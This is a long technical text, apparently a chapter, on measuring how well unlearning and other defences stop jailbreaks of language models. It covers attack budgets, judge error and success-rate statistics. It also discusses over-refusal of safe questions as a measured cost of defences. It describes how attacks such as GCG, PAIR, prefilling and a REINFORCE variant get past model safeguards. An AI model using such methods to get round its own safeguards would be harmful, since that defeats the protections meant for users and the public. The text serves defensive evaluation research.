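Zhang and colleagues filtered the WildAttack collection down to 217 questions. They limit their work to questions that a model should not answer, such as how to make a bomb, and exclude open questions, such as what it thinks about war. The test needs a filter of this kind because answering an acceptable question isn't a failure. Mazeika and colleagues removed or rewrote what they call dual-intent requests for the same reason. For example, a request for an encryption function could come from someone writing security software or ransomware.

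Filtering out ambiguous questions makes a test easier to score but narrows what the result covers. The remaining questions have the most clearly harmful answers, and a model may do better on them than on the ambiguous ones. Test builders should filter by reading the questions before running any model, because a filter that depends on the defended model's answers can remove its failures. They should also publish the number of questions removed and the reasons.

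### What each attack assumes

Attacks differ in the access they need and how many attempts they get. In the table's last column, the settings for the fixed templates come from Zhang and colleagues' tests, and those for the two searches come from Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

| Kind of attack | Access needed | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Sending text | 20 templates in 2024, 10 in 2025, one answer each |
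| Text optimised with gradients | The model's weights | 250 search steps with 512 candidates each, then one answer |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Sending text and reading the answers | Up to 9 answers |
| Prefilled answer | Control over the start of the model's reply | One answer for each prefix |
| Several turns | A continuing conversation | As many turns as the evaluator allows |

Fixed templates are static attacks, meaning they stay the same for every model. Of the ten in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, four use role-play and two use instructions to enter an unrestricted mode. Two more dictate the form of the answer or hide the question in a harmless-looking task, and the last two change the question's structure, for example by splitting it into parts.

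Adaptive attacks adjust the prompt to the model under test. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's weights to optimise a string of text added to the question. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. AutoDAN uses a genetic search, which combines and mutates whole prompts and keeps those that score best. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's answers, so it needs no access to the weights.

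An evaluator needs to rerun an adaptive attack on the defended model. A string optimised for the original model is only a fixed prompt when reused on the defended one, and it may fail simply because the weights have changed. MIX-JAIL consists of prompts collected in advance, so it is a static test in this sense, although Wang and colleagues call it dynamic.

Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can do this, but customers of a hosted model can do it only if the company's interface allows it. Outsiders also can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are secret. A company that keeps its weights private should therefore focus more on templates, rewriting and long conversations. None of the attacks in the 2025 version spreads a request over several turns, so its low rates don't show how well the model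 resists attacks that do.

### How many attempts to allow

An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts looks harmless if the evaluator tries it once, but over 90 independent attempts it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Any comparison of two attacks or two defences therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

The ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that places the request inside layers of fiction and one that repeatedly rewrites it. The fiction attack had one attempt per question and succeeded on 32% of questions, while the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts and succeeded on 64%. When both had at most five attempts, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the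 number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

Attacks that collect the same number of answers can require different amounts of effort. GCG collects only one final answer, but under the settings in the table it can consider 128,000 candidate strings first. PAIR's nine answers require extra work from the attacker model and the judge. A useful report gives the number of answers, the number of search steps and the point at which the attack stops.

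A developer should also test the model at the temperature it will have in use. Temperature controls the randomness of the output. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but repeating a question gives practically the same answer. Many deployed models run at a higher temperature, so a customer who repeats a question may get a different answer.

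### When the attack aims for an opening

GCG normally searches for text that makes the model begin with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". This works well on an ordinary chat model because a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request. Unlearning can make that search fail without making the model safe in general, because many answers in the forget set begin with the same sort of phrase. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the probability of such an opening in response to an unseen harmful question fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion.

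Because the target phrase is so improbable, the search may never find a string that makes the model produce it, and the evaluator then records a failed attack. But the model might still have given a harmful answer that began differently. For example, if a developer trains the bookshop's chatbot never to begin with "The murderer was", an attack that searches for this phrase will fail, even if another prompt would make the chatbot begin "On the last page, the gardener confesses".

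A defence that resists one attack may be weaker against others. Mazeika and colleagues built a defence called R2D2, which ran GCG during training and lowered the probability of the phrases GCG was aiming for. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training helped less against PAIR and other attacks unlike GCG. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) changed the goal of GCG's search from a fixed opening to harmful answers in the model's own words. Circuit Breaker almost always resisted ordinary GCG, but the new version often succeeded against it. Some of the successful answers started with a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

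In Zhang and colleagues' own test on unseen questions, GCG succeeded on 5% against the Mistral model trained with Safe Unlearning, while PAIR succeeded on 26%. PAIR may have done better partly because it doesn't depend on one fixed phrase, though its successes often came on the open-ended requests mentioned earlier.

Prefilling is a useful addition to the test because it supplies the opening of the answer, so the attacker doesn't have to search for one. However, the supplied text usually repeats the harmful question, as in "Here's how to make a bomb:", and so resembles the answers in the forget set. A model that stops after such an opening might not stop after a less familiar one. A reasonable test would include several different prefixes and at least one adaptive attack that takes the whole answer into account.

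### What to compare the result with

A model with a low ASR after unlearning may have been hard to attack already, so the evaluator also needs a baseline. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* uses fine-tuned models, labelled "No Defense", rather than the released versions, which would be the obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned these models on the same harmless dialogues that they mixed into the training of the defended models. This keeps the comparison fair in one respect, because the defended and undefended models then differ only in the training on harmful questions.

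Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless data can itself make a model less safe. Their "No Defense" version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 25% of the unseen questions when they were asked plainly, and to 67.8% of the queries that used a fixed template. The results include no figures for the released model, so readers can't tell how much of this weakness existed before the extra fine-tuning.

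Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks succeed 40% of the time against the released model, 68% against the model fine-tuned on harmless data, and 1% against the unlearned model. Training on the harmful questions has then lowered the success rate by 67 points compared with the same training without them, but a company that replaces the released model with the unlearned one lowers it by only 39 points. Testing the released model as well would provide both the first figure, for researchers who want to know what the method does, and the second, for the company.

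The training on harmful questions includes refusals as well as the unlearning term, so isolating the effect of unlearning requires a third baseline. The supervised fine-tuning described earlier is that baseline.

Starting rates also limit how much a defence can appear to help. On MIX-JAIL, Wang and colleagues measured starting rates of 21.15% for undefended Llama 2 and 16.43% for undefended Llama 3. No defence could have lowered those rates by 70 points, as Safe Unlearning did for Vicuna. Comparing the two tests therefore requires the rates before and after each defence, not just the size of the fall.

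The attack also needs a baseline, in which the evaluator asks the plain question as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plain harmful questions at a temperature of 0.8. With one attempt per question, their language-model judge classified none of the answers as harmful. With 100 attempts per question, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the questions, though the figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand. Against that model, a jailbreak that needed 100 attempts to succeed on half of the questions would have done no better than repeating the plain questions.

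## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and computing the rate

A test with 100 harmful questions and 20 jailbreak prompts produces 2,000 answers, and the evaluator has to label each one harmful or harmless. Plain refusals and complete instructions are easy to label. Answers that fall between the two are harder, and unlearning can produce a lot of them.

Suppose three jailbreak attempts ask the bookshop's chatbot who committed the murder in a novel. In the first, the chatbot writes "Of course, I'd love to tell you who did it!" and stops. In the second, it writes a page of brackets and half-words. In the third, it explains in convincing detail that the cook did it, when the murderer is the gardener. An evaluator who checks only whether the chatbot refused would count three successes, while one who checks whether the customer learned the ending would count none. A paper could therefore report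 an attack success rate of either 100% or 0% for the same replies.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and rubrics

A keyword rule searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It would count all three of the chatbot's replies as successes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that AdvBench's keyword rule mainly detects refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues found that judging success by keywords can be very misleading. They translated 50 harmful requests into four languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three models. Judged by keywords, the attack succeeded in 144 of the 150 combinations of request and model (96.0%). When a language model scored the answers with a rubric, the attack succeeded in 4 (2.7%). Of the 50 final answers they read from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into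 English. Nobody has checked this rubric judge against human labels, but anyone who reads the answers can see that such a translation is not a successful attack.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which answers are harmful. Mazeika and colleagues trained HarmBench's classifier on GPT-4's judgements, and it agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. The 2025 version of *From Theft to Bomb-Making* uses this classifier, which has a reported accuracy of about 94.5%. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues used ShieldLM, which is about 93% accurate and accepts extra rules in plain language. They told it to flag detailed steps and any information that could be misused, but to pass an answer that didn't refuse but was otherwise safe. The change of classifier is one reason not to compare rates from the two versions directly.

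A classifier can fail badly on text unlike its training examples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that flagged answers consisting only of the markers a model uses for unknown words or the end of a text, so its developers had to filter such answers out. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the same classifier on their attacks, it counted the translation attack as successful in 62.7% of cases, far more than the rubric judge did. For an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, it counted no successes, while the rubric judge counted 37.3%. So whether a classifier is too lenient or too strict depends on the kind of answer an attack produces.

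A graded rubric has the judge score separate qualities of an answer. The best-known comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model records whether the answer refuses (r = 1 or 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. Under the instructions, an answer also counts as a refusal if it contains nothing specific that would help with the request, so empty agreement and gibberish should both score 0.

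To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts, and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges differed from the human ratings as follows:

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people scored above 0 | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.39 |
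| HarmBench's classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned small model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.90 |

The last column shows how well each judge ranked the jailbreaks from weakest to strongest against one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The keyword rule's figure is negative because it tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. The comparison favors StrongREJECT because the human raters judged what its rubric was designed to measure, which is how much an answer helps an attacker. HarmBench's classifier still came close to StrongREJECT.

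### Wrong answers that sound harmful

None of these judges reliably detects the third reply, in which the chatbot confidently names the cook. StrongREJECT has the judge rate whether an answer is convincing rather than correct, and choose the higher score when in doubt, so a fluent but useless recipe can score close to 1. Human raters may do no better unless they know the subject.

Such answers seem to be common, because jailbreaks can make a model less competent as well as more compliant. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. Dolphin would answer even without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that worked best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores.

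Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the solutions. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of jailbroken answers}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

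If a model solved 90% of problems originally and 45% of those it answered under a jailbreak, the tax would be 50%. All eight jailbreaks got models to answer mathematics questions, but the tax varied widely. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it very little.

A wrong recipe from an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked. The jailbreak may have made the answer worse, or the original model may never have known the right one. Running the same attack on the original model and comparing the quality of the answers would help separate these explanations.

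Whether a response must be correct for the attack to count as a success depends on the type of harm. Incorrect bomb-making instructions don't help someone build a bomb, but a threatening letter does harm whether or not its claims are true. An evaluator could reasonably use one definition of success for instructions and another for abuse, provided they report the two sets of results separately.

### Three rates from the same labels

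Once every answer has a label, the evaluator still has to choose how to count. Suppose there are n questions with K attempts each, and write J_ij = 1 if the judge labels the answer to question i on attempt j harmful, and 0 otherwise. The per-attempt ASR is the share of harmful answers:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} J_{ij}$$

The per-question ASR, which Zhang and colleagues call ASR-knowledge, is the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeded:

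$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{question}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} J_{ij}$$

An evaluator may also want the rate for an attacker who makes only k of the K attempts. If c_i attempts succeeded on question i, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one success gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{K-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}\right]$$

With k = 1 this is the per-attempt rate, and with k = K it is the per-question rate. Plotting it for every k in between shows how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. The formula suits fixed templates and repeated sampling, but not adaptive attacks, where each attempt depends on the ones before.

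If all attempts were independent and had the same probability p of success, ASR_k would on average be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so even a small p would give a large rate after enough attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison between GCG, with an ASR of 31%, and an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, with an ASR of 89%. GCG had one final answer per question, while the other attack had 392, from which a scoring model chose the best. With 392 independent attempts, a success probability of just 1% would produce at least one success on 98% of questions, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better.

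Repeated sampling without any attack has the same effect. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat each plain question 100 times, the per-question success rate was 50% by the rubric judge, 80% by the trained classifier and 100% by keywords. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. More samples raise the chance of a judging error as well as the chance of a harmful answer.

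Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 160 questions, at a very high temperature. They sampled 50 answers to each plain question and got a per-question rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 questions were hardly harmful, so the small gap may not mean much. The result is still a good reason to check how many attempts were used to compute any per-question rate.

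### Why 4.4% and 45% can both be right

The two rates differed widely in the 2024 results for Safe Unlearning. Zhang and colleagues took 100 GPTFuzzer questions that Vicuna had not seen in unlearning and put each into 20 jailbreak prompts. The per-attempt ASR was 4.4%, or about 88 of the 2,000 answers, but at least one prompt succeeded on 45 of the 100 questions.

If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the expected number of questions with at least one success would be

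$$100\times\left(1-0.956^{20}\right)\approx 59$$

The actual number was lower because some questions were easier to breach than others. Every success on a question raises the per-attempt rate, but only the first raises the per-question rate. If the successes had been clustered as tightly as possible, they would all have fallen on five questions. The result of 45 breached questions is much closer to the independent case, so the successes were spread widely, at about two per breached question. These totals imply that an attacker who picked five of the 20 prompts at random would breach at most about 20 of the 100 questions.

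The 4.4% is the more useful figure for an operator who wants to know how often a random attempt gets through. But anyone who finds the 20 prompts can try them all in a few minutes, and the 45% is more relevant for that person. The gap can be large for other models too. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the best single jailbreak scored an average of 0.74 against GPT-4o, while choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each question gave 0.95.

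The per-question rate is also the better test of the original argument for unlearning. If the model had lost an answer completely, all 20 prompts should have failed to produce it. A single genuine success shows that the model could still give a harmful answer to that question.

Zhang and colleagues reply that many of the flagged answers only express agreement, without harmful detail. This is plausible, because when they attacked their unlearned models with optimised text, some answers began with "Sure, here's a guide" and then turned into a refusal. They also report that even the unsafe answers from Safe Unlearning usually lacked detailed steps. Under the rules they gave ShieldLM, an answer that fails to refuse but is otherwise safe should pass, so flagging empty agreement as unsafe would often be an error by the judge.

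Even a low rate of such errors can produce a high per-question rate. Suppose the model gave no harmful answers, but the judge wrongly flagged 2% of them, independently. With 20 answers per question, the judge would flag at least one answer for 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of the questions. The 45% could therefore greatly overestimate the share of questions the model still answered harmfully. Reading the 88 flagged answers would settle this and take a day at most.

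### How judge errors distort a low rate

Judge errors matter most when true successes are rare, as they should be after unlearning. Let π be the true share of harmful answers. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and Sp (specificity) the share of harmless answers that it passes. The expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed rate} = Se\cdot\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

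Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model answers harmfully 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags about 19 of them. It also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless answers. The observed rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the answers counted as successes are harmless.

The same judge would measure a true rate of 70% as 67%. If unlearning lowered the true rate from 70% to 2%, the measured rate would fall from 67% to 7%, so the defence would look somewhat worse than it was if the judge's error rates stayed constant. But if the unlearned model's harmful answers are terse or garbled, the judge may miss more of them, and the defence would then look better than it was.

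Turning the formula round gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate}-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Applying the same two values to Vicuna's observed 4.4% gives −0.7%, which is impossible. Allowing for a little sampling error, ShieldLM must have wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of those answers. The case is even clearer for HarmBench's classifier, which flagged only 0.8% of the answers that the unlearned Llama 3.1 gave to fixed templates in the 2025 test. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, its false-alarm rate was 0.8%, whereas its general accuracy of 94.5% might suggest a rate nearer 5%.

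A judge's accuracy depends on the mixture of answers. Almost any judge can recognise "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Judges make most of their mistakes on answers that agree to help and then drift off topic, treat the request as fiction, or give general advice close to the subject. Suppose there are 2,000 harmless answers, of which 1,800 are plain refusals and 200 are borderline. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the refusals and 30% of the borderline answers would produce about 62 false alarms, or 3.1% of the total. If another defence doubled the number of borderline answers, the false alarms would nearly double too, with no change in real harm. The table from Souly and colleagues shows the same pattern, with HarmBench's classifier having an average error of 0.090 over all answers but 0.239 over those that people considered at least slightly harmful.

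For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team from the Technical University of Munich and other institutions attacked four open models with five methods and selected answers that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge rated harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and, by the paper's counts, judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped.) The team also tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier, on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

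That result is alarming, but it doesn't mean judges are wrong about half of all answers, because the team left out every answer the first judge had passed as harmless, including most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the labels can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a test of real usefulness might have found even fewer successes.

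Some attacks are especially likely to produce false alarms. Best-of-N, one of the five, makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 times per question, so even a rare judge error is likely to turn up. The REINFORCE version of GCG, another of the five, uses the judge's verdict to guide its search. It had often succeeded against Circuit Breaker where ordinary GCG failed. Part of its advantage could come from finding answers that the judge mislabels, but confirming this would require checking the answers themselves.

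Judge errors can also create a difference between two models where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models answer harmfully half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures follow if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. Real judges' error rates also differ between models. In an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook a cautious style of answer peculiar to Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this error on other models.

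An evaluator should therefore check the judge on answers from each defended model and each kind of attack, instead of relying on its published accuracy. The Munich team recommends reading the flagged answers to find what share are actually harmful, then multiplying the reported rate by that share to remove the false alarms. Estimating the misses also requires reading a random sample of the unflagged answers. If an evaluator read 200 of the 1,912 unflagged answers in the Vicuna test and found them all harmless, up to about 1.5% of the other 1,712, or about 26 answers, could still be harmful. The Munich team also suggests requiring several flagged answers before counting a question as breached, which reduces the effect of a single judge error but may hide a weakness that appears only rarely.

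### How much could be chance

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions. In the 2025 results, the prefilling attack succeeded on none of the 100 unseen questions against either model trained with Safe Unlearning. A true rate of zero would produce that result, but so could a true rate of a few percent. The highest rate that would still give no successes in 100 questions at least 5% of the time comes from solving

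$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$$

which gives p ≈ 3%. A quick approximation for other sample sizes is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% at this level takes about 300 questions without a single success. This limit applies to questions like those in the test. New kinds of question or attack could have a much higher rate.

Using more jailbreak prompts doesn't fully make up for having few questions. If the 2,000 answers behind Vicuna's 4.4% were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 0.9 percentage points. If all 20 prompts always succeeded or failed together on a question, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 4 points. Because the successes are widely spread, the real margin is nearer 0.9 points, but treating every answer as independent still underestimates it.

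Comparisons between defences are less certain still. Against PAIR, the Llama 3.1 model trained with Circuit Breaker gave harmful answers to 7 of 100 unseen questions, and the one trained with Safe Unlearning to 15. Treating these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07\times 0.93}{100}+\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{100}}\approx 0.044$$

The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from −0.6 to 16.6 points. Circuit Breaker may well be better against this attack, but these totals don't establish it. A test would need roughly 240 questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Souly and colleagues calculate that StrongREJECT's full set of 313 questions is enough to estimate a single average score to within 0.05 with 90% confidence.

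Both models faced the same 100 questions, however, so results for each question could be much more informative than the totals. If Circuit Breaker's 7 failures were all among Safe Unlearning's 15, the two defences differed on eight questions, all in Circuit Breaker's favour. Two equally good defences would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If the defences failed on entirely different questions, the split would be 15 to 7, and equally good defences would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Publishing the label for every question would show readers how much the failures overlapped, but only repeating the experiment would show how much the result might change with another training run or another run of PAIR.

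## How far attack success fell in published tests

In the main 2024 test of Safe Unlearning, Zhang and colleagues cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than 90% on questions the models had not seen during unlearning. When Wang and colleagues tried the same method on Llama 3 with their own mixture of attacks, the number fell by about 5%. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different models and attacks.

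### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues put each of 100 unseen GPTFuzzer questions into 20 jailbreak prompts. Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 82.6% of the resulting requests. After Safe Unlearning with 20 training questions the rate was 7.7%, and with 100 training questions it was 4.4%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the first 20 questions, and the other 80 prevented about 66 more harmful answers out of 2,000.

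The table compares the methods, each using 100 training questions. The refusal columns give the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model declined to answer.

| Method | Vicuna, ASR | Vicuna, safe questions refused | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 82.6% | 8.0% | 79.8% | 3.6% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 71.2% | 25.6% | 71.1% | 9.6% |
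| Refusal training alone | 68.6% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| DPO | 11.9% | 37.2% | 14.5% | 13.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a cut-off | 6.1% | 32.8% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 24.0% | 6.9% | 19.6% |

The unlearning term accounts for the difference in attack success rate between refusal training alone and Safe Unlearning. That difference is 64 percentage points for Vicuna and 32 for Mistral, where refusal training alone had already halved the rate.

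DPO and gradient ascent with a cut-off also make harmful answers much less likely, and they achieved most of the fall in attack success that Safe Unlearning did. Making harmful answers even less likely didn't always reduce attack success further. Gradient ascent with a cut-off raised Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers to the GPTFuzzer questions to 860 million, compared with 110,000 for Safe Unlearning, but slightly more attacks succeeded against the model trained with gradient ascent.

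The results on the 217 unseen WildAttack questions were almost the same. Vicuna's attack success rate fell from 84.0% to 5.2% and Mistral's from 78.3% to 5.7%.

New questions weakened the defence a little. After unlearning, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the questions it was trained on when they were disguised with the same jailbreak prompts. The rate was 2.3% when Zhang and colleagues reworded those questions, and around 5% on the two unseen sets. This increase is small compared with the rate before unlearning, which was above 80%.

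The difference between training questions and unseen ones was much larger for DPO when the attacker used GCG to find one string of text that works on many questions. Against Vicuna trained with DPO, the attack succeeded on 7% of training questions and 30% of unseen ones. The figures for Mistral were 10% and 32%. Safe Unlearning held the rate on unseen questions to 1% for Vicuna and 2% for Mistral. These last two figures may overstate how well Safe Unlearning protects a model, because GCG tries to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase.

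Zhang and colleagues most emphasized a comparison with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained on about 100,000 safety examples. Attacks succeeded against it 38.0% of the time, or 21.9% when the prompt included safety instructions. They succeeded less often against Vicuna after unlearning with only 20 questions. Llama 2 also refused more safe questions than Vicuna did, 35.6% without the safety instructions and 58.8% with them. Its tendency to refuse questions containing alarming words evidently gave it little protection from jailbreaks.

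The comparison is weaker evidence about the training methods than it seems, because Meta built Llama 2 to handle a much wider range of risks than a list of plainly harmful questions covers. Zhang and colleagues also didn't apply Safe Unlearning to Llama 2, so their results don't show how much it adds to a model that already has extensive safety training.

### The 2025 results

For the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues switched to newer models and 100 unseen HarmBench questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of fixed templates fell from 67.8% to 0.8%. Prefilling the start of the answer never worked against Llama 3.1 or Mistral after Safe Unlearning, and GCG succeeded on 5% of questions against Mistral.

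PAIR, the rewriting attack, was much harder to stop, partly because it gets several tries at each question. After Safe Unlearning, it still succeeded on 15% of questions against Llama 3.1 and 26% against Mistral. After RMU, it succeeded on 52% against Mistral, and with 100 questions per method, that 26-point gap is too large to be chance. On Llama 3.1, PAIR succeeded less often after Circuit Breaker than after Safe Unlearning (7% versus 15%), though that gap could be chance. Results vary so much within this family of methods that a claim about whether "unlearning" stops an attack means little unless it names the method.

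Zhang and colleagues also ran two more attacks on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. One attack uses prompts that GPTFuzzer generates automatically. The other, DRA, disguises the harmful question and has the model put it back together. "No Defense" is the fine-tuned baseline described earlier.

| Model | Attack | No Defense | Refusal training alone | Safe Unlearning |
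|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTFuzzer | 39% | 48% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DRA | 75% | 81% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | GPTFuzzer | 84% | 22% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | DRA | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Fixed templates | 45.5% | 40.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GCG | 65% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Prefilling | 75% | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Fixed templates | 43.5% | 22.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GCG | 59% | 64% | 5% |
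| Qwen2.5 14B | Prefilling | 86% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Fixed templates | 42.7% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | GCG | 53% | 62% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Prefilling | 90% | 91% | 0% |

Refusal training on plain questions did little against most of these attacks. It roughly halved the success rate of template attacks on the two larger Qwen models, but GCG and prefilling worked about as well as before. With the unlearning term added, no rate in the table exceeds 14%.

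The method also showed no sign of weakening as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test these models against PAIR, the strongest attack, or count how many harmless requests the models refused, though such refusals are the method's main drawback.

The attacks with the highest remaining success rates, PAIR and DRA, change the question itself. Templates, GCG and prefilling usually leave the question intact and add text around it. Safe Unlearning trains on plainly worded questions, so it would make sense for rewording to weaken the defence, but the evidence for this pattern comes from only a few attacks.

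### What the protection costs

On Llama 3.1, Safe Unlearning raised the number of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model refused from 10 (4.0%) to 74 (29.6%). Circuit Breaker raised it only to 13 (5.2%). Most users would see a much lower refusal rate, because few of their questions sound as dangerous as XSTest's. Someone who often asks about medicines, weapons law or computer security might see many refusals.

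On these figures, Circuit Breaker looks like the better choice for Llama 3.1, since it also did at least as well against PAIR. But it tends to produce nonsense, and a count of refusals can miss harmless questions that the model answered with garbled text. A developer comparing the two methods should therefore read some of the answers to safe questions.

Unlearning can cause fewer refusals than it did on Llama 3.1. Lu and colleagues tested Eraser with 150 harmless questions they wrote about harmful subjects, such as "What are the hazards of firearms?" Llama 2 refused one more question after Eraser than before, a rise of 0.66 percentage points. Their models with adversarial training refused many more, and two of them refused the question about firearms. Eraser's narrower retain set may be why the model can still discuss such subjects. The result is hard to compare with that of Wang and colleagues,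 who ran XSTest on Llama 2 and found that refusals rose from 28.8% to 33.3% after Eraser.

General ability fell less than attack success. In 2024, Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 94% to 90% after Safe Unlearning. On VicunaEval, a similar test with 80 questions, it fell from 87.5% to 81.3%, a difference of five questions. Refusal training alone lowered the rates to 90% and 85%, so most of the combined loss occurred without unlearning. None of the three Qwen models lost more than 0.2 points out of ten on MT-Bench or 0.5 percentage points on MMLU.

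Eraser kept Llama 2's MMLU score within 0.01 points of the original, but training the model to refuse jailbreak prompts that had succeeded lowered it from 47.0% to 42.4%. MMLU is multiple choice, so it can fail to detect damage to a model's writing, as the experiment without a retain set showed.

### Requests that unlearning handles badly

Answering some harmful requests takes very little specific information. Zhang and colleagues found that Safe Unlearning did poorly on persuasive writing, such as the article playing down a genocide, and on requests involving implicit bias or harms that depend on context. Similarly, the bookshop's chatbot could lose the ending of every detective novel and still write a spiteful review that puts readers off a good one, because nothing in the review would have been in the forget set.

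Implicit bias causes a similar problem. A job advertisement worded to discourage older applicants may contain no sentence that looks harmful by itself. A forget set of bomb recipes and hacking plans contains few examples of such text, and a forget set full of subtly biased advertisements could teach the model to avoid advertisements in general.

Harm that depends on context is harder still. A friendly message asking a woman where she will be on Friday evening is harmless from a colleague but alarming from a stalker. Making the model less likely to write that message would hurt the colleague too. The model would have to judge the situation, and it doesn't learn to do that from a method that only makes certain answers less likely.

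Unlearning did noticeably worse in some of the 16 AIR-Bench risk categories, but the 240 questions are too few to rank the categories precisely. Each category has 15 questions on average, so a single answer changes its rate of harmful answers by almost 7 percentage points. If 3 of 15 answers were harmful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 48%.

A low overall ASR can hide these failures because many of HarmBench's standard requests are for instructions, which the method handles well. A company mainly concerned about propaganda or harassment should test those separately, and may be better protected by a classifier that checks the finished answer than by unlearning.

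### Tests by other groups

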